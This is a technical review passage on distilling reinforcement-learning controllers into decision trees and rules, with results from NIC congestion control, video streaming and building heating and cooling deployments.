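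An and colleagues' planner is easier to update than a finished policy, because its temperature model can be retrained on new building data. Computing 100 labels took about 28 minutes, at 16.8 seconds each. A program can repeat the leaf-by-leaf proof for the new tree, but a person has to read the tree again. Editing a threshold in a small tree by hand may be quicker than using the teacher, if somebody understands why the threshold is there. An engineer who wrote the tree would know, but distillation doesn't explain the thresholds it produces.

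### What engineers have deployed

In data centres, the main reason to replace a neural network has been speed. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022) distilled a neural network policy into decision trees in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*. The policy sets how fast a computer sends data, to avoid congestion, and had to run on the computer's network card within about 2 microseconds. A compressed version of the original type of neural network took 450 microseconds per decision, a simpler neural network took 17, and the trees took 0.9.

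With 64 data flows on real cards, the trees delivered 86% of the connection's capacity and lost fewer than two packets per flow, while the simpler network delivered 31% and lost about 60,000. The two policies performed almost identically in a simulation that gave them the same decision time, so the trees' advantage came from speed. With only 16 flows, the network did slightly better. Fuhrer and colleagues also ran the trees on a live cluster of 64 computers. Across all their tests, the trees never lost more packets than either of two established methods.

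This teacher was too slow to keep, but its student is not very readable. A single small tree performed poorly, so the policy adds up the outputs of as many as ten trees, each up to four levels deep. Fuhrer and colleagues explained the policy by feeding in nine combinations of past and present congestion and looking at the outputs, which one could also do with a neural network. For example, the policy raises the sending rate by 15% if the connection has just gone from congested to underused, but by only 5% if it was already underused.

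Metis also made controllers faster. Its video tree came within 0.6% of Pensieve's quality score and cut the extra page-loading time from 9.36 seconds to 0.06. For a system that schedules data flows, the tree lost less than 2% in performance and made decisions about 27 times faster. Meng and colleagues ran prototypes of these trees in a web browser and on a test network, and put one on a programmable network card, but they did not report using them in a production service.

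Many existing building control systems cannot easily run a neural network but can run if-then rules. In Razzano and colleagues' simulation, the extracted rules used 3% more electricity than the network and about 16% less than the better of two standard control methods. Cho and Park (2021), in *Explainable RL and Rule Reduction for Better Building Control*, extracted a tree of depth 4 for cooling an office building in South Korea. Over three days, in a model fitted to the building's data, the tree saved 29.1% of the energy and its DQN teacher saved 31.9%.

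Razzano and colleagues also summarise a field study in 27 rooms of a real building, apparently the one that Bursill, O'Brien and Beausoleil-Morrison (2020) report in *Multi-zone field study of rule extraction control*. The teacher was a planner that used models of the rooms. In the cooling season, the planner saved 42% of the energy and the extracted rules saved 27%. In the heating season, the planner saved 18% and the rules saved 33%. Extracted rules would not normally do so much better than their teacher, so differences in weather or in how the rooms were used may explain part of the result.

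A controller can be deployed in a building without distillation. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* also tested a decision tree that a search had found without a teacher. Neural controllers are sometimes used directly, although *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* says that energy companies have been slow to adopt them because they are black boxes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes one that trained entirely in simulation and then ran the heating in an occupied home, where it kept the temperature within the comfortable range without further training.
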